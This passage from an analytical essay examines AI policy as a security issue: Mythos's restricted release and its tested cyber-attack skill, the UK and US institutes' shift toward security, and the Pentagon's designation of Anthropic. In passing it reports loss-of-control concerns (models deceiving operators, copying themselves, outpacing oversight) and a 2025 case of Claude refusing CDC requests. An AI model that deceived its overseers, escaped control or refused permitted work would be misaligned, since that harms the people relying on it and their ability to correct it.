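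The companies have a case, but it rests on ordinary arguments about costs and delays, which a legislator could accept without believing that the country's survival is at stake. A state law that binds only American developers raises their costs without protecting anyone from a Chinese model, and complying with dozens of different laws costs more than complying with one. OpenAI noted that a new transmission line can take ten years or more, a long time in this industry. Anthropic warned that developers short of electricity might move abroad, where a foreign government could steal or seize their models.

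Abiri argues that the Regulation Sacrifice fails even on its own terms, because it depends on three assumptions:

- **The lead will last.** Abiri replies that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine percent to two in thirteen months.
- **Rules slow developers down a lot.** Abiri thinks clear rules often help them, since companies hesitate to invest when they can't tell what they will be liable for.
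- **Speed makes the country safer overall.** Abiri expects the reverse, because unregulated models would help propagandists first, then people who want biological weapons, and might eventually escape human control.

The first reply is weaker than it looks. A lead of only months is less reason to give up safety rules, but those months can still matter a great deal to someone repairing software before attackers get the same tools. Abiri also makes the companies sound more alike than they were, quoting Anthropic as wanting to remove "regulatory and procedural barriers to rapid AI deployment". In Anthropic's submission that sentence continues "at the federal agencies", so it was about how the government buys and uses AI, not about safety rules for developers. The criticism fits OpenAI and Google much better, since both wanted to be free of state laws.

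The White House published its plan in July 2025. Anthropic said that many of the recommendations reflected its own, though it still wanted strict export controls and transparency standards. OpenAI was pleased that the plan tied the American lead to chips, data, talent and energy. These reactions are weak evidence that the companies persuaded anyone, because the administration had wanted faster development and lighter regulation before it asked for proposals. Overriding state laws was harder. OpenAI had acknowledged in a footnote that this would take an act of Congress. The House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation in May 2025, but it did not become law. The rivalry argument therefore led at most to measures adopted through ordinary channels, which is the third step of the scale.

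### From GPT-2 to Mythos

OpenAI warned as early as February 2019 that its GPT-2 model, which could continue a piece of writing for a page or more, could be dangerous. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explains that the company withheld the full model because it feared people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. OpenAI released a much smaller version, calling the decision an experiment and saying it was not sure the decision was right. It also suggested that governments monitor how such technology spread and affected society.

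VentureBeat pointed out at the time that outsiders could not fully verify the results without the model. The Gradient essay *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended OpenAI's decision to withhold it on the grounds that fake media had never been so easy to produce. OpenAI reported that August that Hugging Face had also decided not to release a large model of its own, and that researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had held back the larger versions of theirs.

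OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in stages and the full model in November 2019, when it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Its research partners had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. But in a survey, people rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the next largest version. It is hard to say whether the caution was necessary. GPT-2 may not have been much use to propagandists, the delay may have helped, or some misuse may have gone unnoticed. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

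Several people who wrote the GPT-2 announcement, including Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, later founded Anthropic. In April 2026 the company made a similar argument about a far more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that Mythos could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans, and that it had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

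Anthropic said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. Through Project Glasswing, it would give access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and repair flaws. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits and offered to help officials assess the risks. In the same announcement, Anthropic argued from rivalry as well as danger, adding that the new capabilities were another reason why the United States and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology".

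The British government's AI Security Institute tested Mythos independently. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on expert-level exercises that no model could complete before April 2025. Mythos was also the first model to finish a simulated attack on a corporate network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The institute estimated that the attack would take a person 20 hours. But the simulated network had no active defenders, and Mythos was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the testers could not say whether it could break into a well-defended system. It also failed a second simulation, which a newer version completed a month later (Shah 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

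These results support Anthropic's claim of a large advance, although the institute tested the model's skill at attacks and did not check the count of thousands of flaws. They also make the fears about Mythos better founded than those about GPT-2. Still, the restriction was fairly brief. In June Anthropic launched Fable 5, a model of the same class for general use, which went offline days later after a government export control order.

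### Claims that only a developer can check

In *Digital Disaster, Cyber Security, and the Copenhagen School* (2009), Lene Hansen and Helen Nissenbaum named the authority that experts have in technical security matters "technification". Few politicians or voters can judge a claim about computer code, so when someone presents a security problem as technical, only experts seem qualified to discuss it. They also seem neutral, as if they were only reporting how the machines work. Any political choices in their recommendations, such as whom to protect first, can then pass as technical findings, and people who object to them look uninformed.

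Hansen and Nissenbaum wrote about computer networks, where independent experts can often study the same attack and reach a different conclusion. Claims about a private AI model are harder to dispute because the developer can deny access even to outside experts. Some of Anthropic's claims about Mythos were easier to check than others. Once developers had repaired the flaw in OpenBSD, anyone with the skill could examine it. For many unrepaired flaws, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from a document. A hash does not reveal what the document says, but it lets people confirm later that nobody has changed it. Until Anthropic released the documents, the public had to take its word for the total number of flaws.

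Checking what Mythos could do required access to it. The British institute had early access, as the law firm Stephenson Harwood explains. It had also been running the same kinds of tests since 2023, so it could compare Mythos with earlier models. Such testing is a good answer to technification for the technical claims. But no test could show that Anthropic had chosen the right organizations to protect first, or that the United States must keep a decisive lead. Those are political judgements, and an expert in software flaws has no special authority to make them.

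*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a study of access to frontier models by the British defence think tank RUSI, is mainly concerned with accountability. RUSI sees good reasons for giving some users more access than others, but asks who sets the levels, by what published criteria, and how users who are refused access can appeal. It contrasts an American executive order of June 2026, under which the government can preview models above a classified threshold, with the European Union's AI Act, a public law that sets out officials' powers to demand access. Publishing the criteria would let people see which parts of a decision were political, even though it would not make them experts.

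### Publicity or concern

Some people dismissed the Mythos announcement as a publicity stunt. A company that calls its model too dangerous to release is also advertising how powerful it is, and Anthropic planned to charge the project's participants once their credits ran out. The British tests gave Anthropic another selling point. In *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (2026), the developer Simon Willison reports Drew Breunig's observation that the model did better the more computing the testers paid for, so defenders have a strong incentive to keep spending.

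There is also evidence that the warnings are sincere. Anthropic kept its most capable model from ordinary customers who would have paid for it, and in 2019 some of its founders had made a similar argument for withholding a model that OpenAI would otherwise have given away. Willison, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (2026), thought the restriction sounded necessary. RUSI believes that people who fear the danger and people who want to impress investors have long worked side by side in these companies. That seems likely, and one person can have both motives.

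A claim is better evidence of sincerity when acting on it would burden the company making it. Anthropic's support for required testing meets that standard because Anthropic would have to do the tests. Its request to keep H20 chips out of China is weaker evidence because Nvidia would lose the sales. OpenAI's position on copyright would have saved it money. But a company's motives don't determine whether it is right about a danger, so the British tests are better evidence about Mythos than any guess about Anthropic's motives.

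### When the government makes the request

Companies can also be the audience for a security claim. The executive order of June 2026 makes the government's preview of new models voluntary, so officials need the developers' consent. RUSI points out that developers have a commercial reason to consent, since a trusted partner may find it easier to win government contracts. Refusing can be risky, as Anthropic knew from its dispute with the Pentagon earlier that year, and RUSI warns that "what is offered voluntarily can also be commanded". A company that agrees for either reason gives the measure formal support but may not believe in the threat. RUSI thinks a shared standard for access would make such pressure easier to resist, because each company now negotiates alone.

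Developers would find a request to stop research harder to accept. For example, if AI models found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank payments and private messages, a security agency might ask the developers to pause this work. If they restricted access to the findings but continued the research, they would show partial acceptance on the four-step scale, because they would have agreed that the findings were dangerous but not that the work should pause.

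Hardly anyone outside the companies and the government could check how serious the weaknesses were, so this would be another case of technification, with a security agency among the experts. The agency might also have its own interests. If it broke foreign codes as well as protecting its own country's communications, a weakness that nobody else knew about would be useful for codebreaking.

Whether the developers should agree to a pause would depend largely on how soon others would find the same weaknesses. If rivals were close behind, a pause would mostly delay the people who could design replacements. The best argument for a pause is that replacing cryptography across banks, phones and government systems takes years, and spies could steal each new finding in the meantime. Outside cryptographers could debate how close the rivals were without seeing the findings.

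## The British and American AI safety institutes turn to security

The British institute that tested Mythos opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. That June, the American government turned its own AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Neither government declared an emergency or asked legislators to approve the change, but both expanded their institute's security duties. The Copenhagen School's model starts with a claim about survival, so it has trouble explaining changes like these. A rival group of scholars, the Paris School, thinks issues usually become security matters through such changes.

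### Britain drops bias and keeps loss of control

When Rishi Sunak announced the British institute, he promised that it would explore "all the risks, from social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme, Computer Weekly reported. He had already put £100 million into the taskforce that preceded it. According to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI, and the staff would begin with four kinds of test:

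- **Dual-use capabilities:** whether a model could help someone to hack computers, make weapons or spread disinformation.
- **Societal impacts:** psychological harm, loss of privacy, biased outputs, discrimination and damage to democracy.
- **System safety and security:** how well a model's safeguards stand up to attack.
- **Loss of control:** whether a model can deceive its operators, copy itself or adapt when people try to intervene.

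British ministers wrote that the institute would cover both safety and security. They added that only governments could test for national security dangers, because testers needed very sensitive knowledge. The institute would not regulate, certify a model as safe or decide whether a company could release it.

Peter Kyle, the technology secretary in the Labour government that followed, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, he also announced a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office, starting with AI-made images of child sexual abuse. The institute would also work with the defence ministry's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre. It would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

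Ten days later Kyle (2025) explained the change in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee. He wrote that his department would deal with bias through a scheme that supports ways of reducing discrimination, and through its work on AI assurance, which checks that organizations adopt AI responsibly. He also wrote that future risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from criminals and hostile states, so loss of control remained a concern.

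The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* records that in July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up Kyle's old department and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung would also be security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce. The AI Security Institute now describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, and it develops and tests ways to reduce those risks.

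The AI Security Institute's research is still fairly broad. It found that two recent open-weight models were about as good at cyber tasks as private models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. It has also published a study in *Science* on how chatbots persuade people, a subject ministers had listed under societal impacts in 2023.

### America drops the word "safety"

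The US Commerce Department announced its institute in the same week of November 2023. The staff were to write standards for testing models and authenticating AI-generated content, and guidance that regulators could use against algorithmic discrimination. A year later, still under President Biden, the institute took charge of a taskforce on AI's national security risks, with members from the departments of defense, energy and homeland security.

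Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, announced the name change on June 3, 2025. He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. But most of the centre's duties listed in the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) concern national security. The centre would test for "demonstrable risks" such as cyber attacks and biological and chemical weapons. It would search adversaries' AI systems for back doors, assess the state of international competition, and develop its tests with the same three departments and the intelligence agencies. It would also resist "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology and help the United States dominate international AI standards.

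Carvao (2025) found Lutnick's language somewhat contradictory, because the centre was supposed to enforce national security standards without letting them limit anyone. The new duties don't mention discrimination or the risk of a model escaping human control. The word "demonstrable" made that risk harder to add, since in 2025 it was still mostly a prediction.

The administration hired a director for the centre in April 2026 and fired him within days, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and that the head of the centre's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), took over as acting director. By August, members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely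 AI systems performed.

The American institute now has a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence". In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited a report in The Information. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, the science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The centre still does some public work. In NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), published in late November, it asked for comment on draft guidance for measuring uplift, or how much a model adds to what people could do without it. The centre is no longer the government's only tester, since the National Security Agency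 does classified testing of models.

### Security as daily work

The Paris School is named after the city where its best-known member, the political sociologist Didier Bigo, worked. Bigo studied European police, border guards and intelligence officers in the 1980s and 1990s, when migration was becoming a security issue. He thought that politicians' speeches explained only part of the change. Officials who had worked on terrorism and organized crime were extending the same methods to migrants, with shared databases, risk profiles and joint agencies. The state might already have been treating migration as a security problem for years before a minister declared it one. The officials also competed with one another for budgets and missions, and this competition helped determine which dangers the state took seriously. Outsiders found it hard to disagree because the officials held the files and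 the statistics.

Thierry Balzacq, one of the scholars who reviewed securitization theory in 2016, made a related argument that policy instruments such as databases and screening procedures have an idea of the threat built into them, and that this idea spreads as officials use them. For example, the European Union created Eurodac, a fingerprint database, to work out which country should handle an asylum claim, and later let police search it for suspects. An asylum seeker's fingerprints could then turn up in a criminal investigation, although nobody had needed to claim that asylum seekers threatened Europe's survival. Speeches and audiences are still central to Balzacq's other work.

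The two accounts lead to different expectations:

| | Copenhagen School | Paris School |
|---|---|---|
| **How it starts** | Someone with authority claims that survival is at stake. | Officials apply security methods to a new subject. |
| **Who decides** | An audience accepts or rejects the claim. | Professionals decide through budgets, data and expertise. |
| **When practice changes** | After the audience accepts the claim. | Before any public claim, or without one. |
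| **What results** | Measures that break ordinary rules. | Routine measures that add up. |

The timing of the British change supports the Paris School. National security dangers already came first on the institute's list of tests in 2023. When Kyle announced the new name, he said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. Both men had an interest in reassuring researchers who had joined a safety institute, but the 2023 list supports what they said.

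Kyle did use some of the grammar of security. He promised protection from people who would use AI "against our institutions, democratic values, and way of life", which identifies something to defend and an enemy to defend it from. But he asked for no exceptional power and needed nobody's agreement, since a minister can rename part of his own department. On the Copenhagen model this is ordinary administration, not securitization, so someone using only that model would have little to say about it.

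The American case is even harder to explain from speeches. Lutnick accused his predecessors of using national security as a pretext. Taken alone, this sounds like an attempt at desecuritization. A researcher who coded his statement by its tone might conclude that officials were ceasing to treat AI as a security issue, when the centre was in fact taking on more security duties. The centre's taskforce with the defence and energy departments also predated his announcement.

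Still, the Paris School explains the start of these changes better than what came later. Politicians chose to drop the work on bias, fire the American director and move the centre's staff closer to the White House. The British institute's scientists also do not fit well among Bigo's "professionals of security", a term he used for people such as police and intelligence officers. Internal records would be a better test than announcements. If they showed that defence and intelligence officials had been choosing the tests since 2023, and that projects of no use to them had lost funding, the Paris account would be much stronger. If the tests changed only after Kyle and Lutnick gave their instructions, politicians mattered more than routines. Even that would not be enough to support the Copenhagen account, which also requires an audience and a broken rule. On the four-step scale, both changes reach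 the third step at most.

### Fewer harms, lower standards

Critics make two complaints about the turn to security. The first, which has better evidence, is that the institutes now look at fewer harms. UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* reports that Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said the government seemed to be pivoting from "safety" to "national security". The critics are right about bias. Kyle said his department would take care of it, but that department no longer exists. A biased model that wrongly refuses people jobs or benefits may hurt far more people than a chemical weapon that nobody builds. The critics have a weaker case against the British institute on loss of control and persuasion, since it still works on both.

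The second complaint is that talk of security weakens safety standards. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, start from the way engineers have traditionally judged dangerous technology, in which somebody first has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb, proposed that nuclear power should expose people to no more risk than they accept in everyday life, about 100 deaths a year per million people. He believed that in a democracy experts should estimate the risk, and the decision about how much to accept should reflect public values.

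No government has set a comparable limit for AI. Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies and AI safety organizations have set their own instead. They say these groups use a supposed race with China and speculative fears of extinction to hurry AI into military use under lower standards than other defence equipment must meet. They also accuse the groups of borrowing respected engineering terms without keeping their meaning. A "safety case", for example, traditionally means a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Khlaaf and West call this "safety revisionism", and they expect it to harm national security because an adversary could exploit unreliable models inside weapons and power grids.

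This is a good argument about military purchasing, but it fits the two institutes less well. The British institute reports what a model can do without judging whether that is safe enough, which is the gap Khlaaf and West describe. But ministers made that choice in 2023, when the institute still had "Safety" in its name, so there was no safety threshold for the name change to lower.

The *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025), published by the AI Now Institute, where Khlaaf and West work, criticizes the British change more directly. It treats the partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that Britain was turning towards using frontier AI in defence. Kyle described the partnership as assessing the dual-use scientific capabilities of AI, which is closer to studying a danger than to buying a weapon. The criticism would apply if the armed forces later bought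 a model because the institute had tested it.

### What the security label bought

Defenders of the change reply that an institute with a narrower remit is better than no institute, and that governments sceptical of AI safety will still pay for security. The American institute, created under Biden, survived under an administration that disliked AI regulation. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, thought the institute's core mission had continued under a new name because it had bipartisan support.

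That support has not yet brought much money. Congress gave the centre up to $10 million for fiscal year 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). In June a House committee voted unanimously to establish it in law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, with $20 million a year through 2032. Jay Obernolte, the bill's Republican sponsor, called that amount "insufficient" and offered an amendment proposing $100 million. He later withdrew it, along with another that would have removed a cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire.

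ABC News estimates that the British institute's annual budget is about eight times the American centre's. In October 2026 the government promised the institute another £120 million, which HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists under "AI Security" beside new spending on biological and cyber defence. The security label may have helped win that money, but it can't explain why Britain spends so much more than the United States, where the centre took on a similar security role. Sunak had already provided £100 million for the work when the government still called it safety.

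Despite its name, the AI Security Institute still raises the loss-of-control problem from the 2023 list. In late November, its directors wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham that they believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). They also saw "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham quoted their conclusion to a parliamentary committee, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

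Being close to the country's leader is less clearly an advantage in Washington. ABC News reported that some people hoped working near Trump would bring the centre more prominence and money, while others feared that officials would soften or bury its findings to please the technology industry. Outsiders will find it hard to tell which group is right unless the centre starts publishing its test results again.

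## The Pentagon names Anthropic a supply chain risk

The British and American institutes took on more security work gradually and with little public argument, but the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic broke out suddenly and in public. The dispute began over two conditions in a contract. In February 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of endangering the country, and Hegseth named it a supply chain risk, a label Congress had created with foreign spies and saboteurs in mind.

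### The contract dispute

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's family of models, since 2024. Anthropic lifted many of its usual restrictions for them, including the one on offensive cyber operations, but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These two limits concerned no one at the Pentagon for two years, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). While they were in force, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after eighteen months of vetting, and then an agreement worth up to $200 million.

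In autumn 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on a new military platform, and the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered similar wording to be added to every AI contract. In *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, Rosen connects this order to a wider push to outpace China. Hegseth said in his strategy memorandum that moving too slowly was a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what its makers intend.

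From December to March, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft terms by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers did not anticipate when they wrote existing laws. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if the two sides could not agree.

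Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to drop its limits. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, Trump posted an order telling every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation on X and said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

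### Two letters under two laws

Accounts of the case name different statutes because Hegseth used two. Rosen mentions only section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, while the appeals court in Washington ruled on section 4713 of title 41. Anthropic received two letters on March 4, one under each law, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*. Anthropic challenged them in different courts, with opposite results.

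| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| **Origin** | Defence authorization act for fiscal year 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| **Court** | US District Court in San Francisco | US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| **Result** | Designation unlawful (August 27, 2026) | Designation upheld, 2–1 (September 25, 2026) |

Congress wrote section 3252 because the Pentagon was buying information technology from a global market, where a hostile supplier might hide something harmful in its products. The statute applies where an adversary might sabotage a national security system, tamper with it by adding an "unwanted function", or otherwise undermine it. The secretary can exclude such a supplier from those systems without the notice and hearing that a contractor facing a ban normally gets, presumably because most foreign adversaries have no right to either.

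Other safeguards take the place of a hearing. The secretary must consult procurement officials and determine in writing that no less intrusive measure would work. He must also tell Congress which alternatives he considered and why he rejected them. The Pentagon's regulations also require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence.

No secretary had ever applied the label to an American company. Rosen cites China's Huawei as the kind of vendor the label was meant for, and notes that the Pentagon could simply have ended the contract or invited new bids. Anthropic had also announced its restrictions, whereas Congress was worried about concealed ones. Section 3252 does not let a secretary remove a company from civilian agencies or forbid contractors to deal with it on unrelated business, both of which Trump and Hegseth had tried to do.

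### A supplier as the threat

The NSCAI had presented China as the threat, and the signers of the extinction statement had presented AI itself as the threat. Trump and Hegseth presented a domestic developer and its terms of service as the threat. Trump wrote that Anthropic was putting American lives at risk and national security "in JEOPARDY". Hegseth accused it of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The referent object was the armed forces' freedom to act under elected leaders, and the posts had the priority and urgency of a securitizing move.

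The government's argument is better than its posts suggest. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI) made it more calmly, saying that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business but cannot become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Voters can remove a president but not Amodei, and a commander who plans with an AI model can't stop in the middle of an operation to ask whether the supplier approves. Michael's account of a December 2025 meeting supports this argument. He said Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to either limit.

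Amodei replied that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical way to enforce its limits on that use. With these limits, Anthropic was describing what its product could safely do, and a customer who disagreed could buy a different product.

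The reply is stronger for weapons than for surveillance. A manufacturer is well placed to judge whether its product is reliable enough to fire on people without supervision, and tests can check that judgement. The objection to surveillance depends partly on the view that the law is out of date, which is a political judgement that belongs to legislators, who had not made it. The Pentagon considered Anthropic's restrictions unnecessary because military policies or legislation already covered them, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic's request for relief from defence department's advance*. Rosen points out that the main directive on autonomous weapons is internal policy, which the department can rewrite without Congress. She regards contracts as a poor substitute for legislation, whichever side writes them.

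This was a reason for the Pentagon to change suppliers, and everyone in the California case, including Anthropic, agreed that it could. But the Pentagon needed a further argument to treat Anthropic as a potential saboteur.

### What the judges accepted

Rita Lin, the federal judge in San Francisco, ruled first. On March 26 she temporarily blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's ban on dealing with Anthropic and the section 3252 designation, which she thought were probably unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. When she asked about the ban on commercial dealings, the government's lawyer conceded that it had "absolutely no legal effect at all" and said he didn't know why Hegseth had announced it. Lin (2026) left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude by lawful means. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the Pentagon's technology chief said afterwards that the ban still stood, and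 Lin's order had left the section 4713 designation in place.

On April 8, three appeals court judges in Washington refused to suspend that second designation. According to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtained AI during the war with Iran. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported that the judges expedited the case because they accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm.

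Lin issued the final ruling on August 27, after the government had abandoned its main technical argument. In a four-page memorandum of March 2, Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. Anthropic showed that it could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. Government lawyers then argued that the company might slip something harmful into a later version. But the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each version before anyone uses it, and the lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model.

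That left "trust", as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California put it. Michael's reasons for distrusting Anthropic included its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin ruled that the government had punished protected speech, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied Anthropic a chance to respond before acting. She also ruled that the designation failed under section 3252, because an open disagreement about contract terms was not covert sabotage and the procedure was faulty. Michael, who was negotiating the contract, had written the risk assessment in place of the intelligence under secretary, and nobody had recorded any discussion of less intrusive measures. Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and cleared several agencies that had taken no action or only temporary steps.

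Lin also thought the stated fear was a pretext. She cited Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act, which would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a military can depend on a product and still distrust its maker, and dependence makes the distrust more serious. Michael's March 4 email to Amodei is harder to reconcile with the stated fear. He wrote that "we are very close here" on a new contract, the day after Hegseth formally designated the company.

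On September 25 the appeals court upheld the section 4713 designation. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing work the department considered authorized (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority considered it the secretary's job to weigh the risks of a new technology. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She had suggested at the May hearing that the department had overreached, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

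The judges applied different statutes, but they also disagreed about what an open refusal implies about future conduct. Lin saw no reason to infer from a company's publicly stated limits that it would secretly build limits into its models. Katsas thought the secretary could reasonably worry that it would. The worry has some basis, because developers do train values into their models. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic helped to fix the problem. A future model might refuse a military task even if nobody had sabotaged it, and testers could miss a refusal that occurs only in rare conditions. But the same is true of every developer's models, and it would be odd to suspect a company of hiding limits that it defends in the newspapers.

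The majority's approval also doesn't mean the judges agreed that Anthropic was dangerous. They asked whether Hegseth's fear was reasonable and deferred considerably to his judgment on national security. In securitization theory, this is formal support, and we can infer little from it about the judges' moral support. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that they relied on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling when Congress's own words describe a different kind of threat.

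Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not answered by late November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. At the start of December, the Pentagon could therefore still keep Claude out of its own supply chain under section 4713, but Lin had ruled the other designation and the two wider bans unlawful.

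### Agencies, Congress, rivals and the public

Federal agencies obeyed Trump's order at once. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude the same day, and State Department staff received instructions to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP", with "per POTUS" (the president) as the reason. The government's court record contains no sign that the civilian agencies had assessed the danger for themselves, so their obedience shows Trump's authority over them but does not show that he had convinced them of the danger.

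Some agencies went back to Anthropic soon after Lin's injunction. News reports that she cited said the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, and NASA had started using Mythos, the model that Anthropic had withheld from general release. In April, White House officials talked with Amodei about working together. In June, Trump said that Anthropic was no longer a threat, but government lawyers kept defending the label in both courts.

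The law requires the secretary to notify Congress, but he does not need its consent. Hegseth sent six identical notices to congressional committees without the required account of alternatives. Lin observed that Congress had not requested more information, but this silence is neither moral nor formal support.

Rival companies had a commercial reason to accept the Pentagon's terms. Canadian Lawyer reported that OpenAI and xAI did so, and that OpenAI completed its agreement as Hegseth was designating Anthropic a supply chain risk. Yet Rosen notes that OpenAI's contract reportedly restricts using its AI for mass domestic surveillance or to direct fully autonomous weapons. If so, the Pentagon accepted restrictions from OpenAI close to those it had called intolerable from Anthropic. The contract is not public, so outsiders can't compare the wording. Amodei told Anthropic employees that OpenAI's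 safeguards were "safety theater".

Employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the appeals court, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. So did retired senior military officers, former national security officials, 149 former judges, Catholic theologians, the American Civil Liberties Union and the libertarian Cato Institute. AFPI filed the only outside brief for the government. These briefs come from organized groups and don't measure public opinion, but a claim about endangered troops should have persuaded the retired officers and security officials first.

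Hegseth's most important audience may have been other suppliers. Lin concluded that Hegseth wanted to make a public example of Anthropic, and such an example can influence companies even if they don't believe the accusation. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. Trade associations told the court that their members feared the same treatment. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it several billion dollars in 2026 and at least half its defence-related revenue.

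The designation is an extraordinary measure, the fourth step on the four-step scale, because no American company had received the label before. In the Copenhagen School's model, an actor persuades an audience before breaking a rule, but here officials acted first. Hegseth announced the conclusion on a Friday, and Michael wrote the supporting analysis the following Monday. Officials looked for acceptance in court, where they have so far won it for one of the two designations.

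### Whether Anthropic's own warnings were used against it

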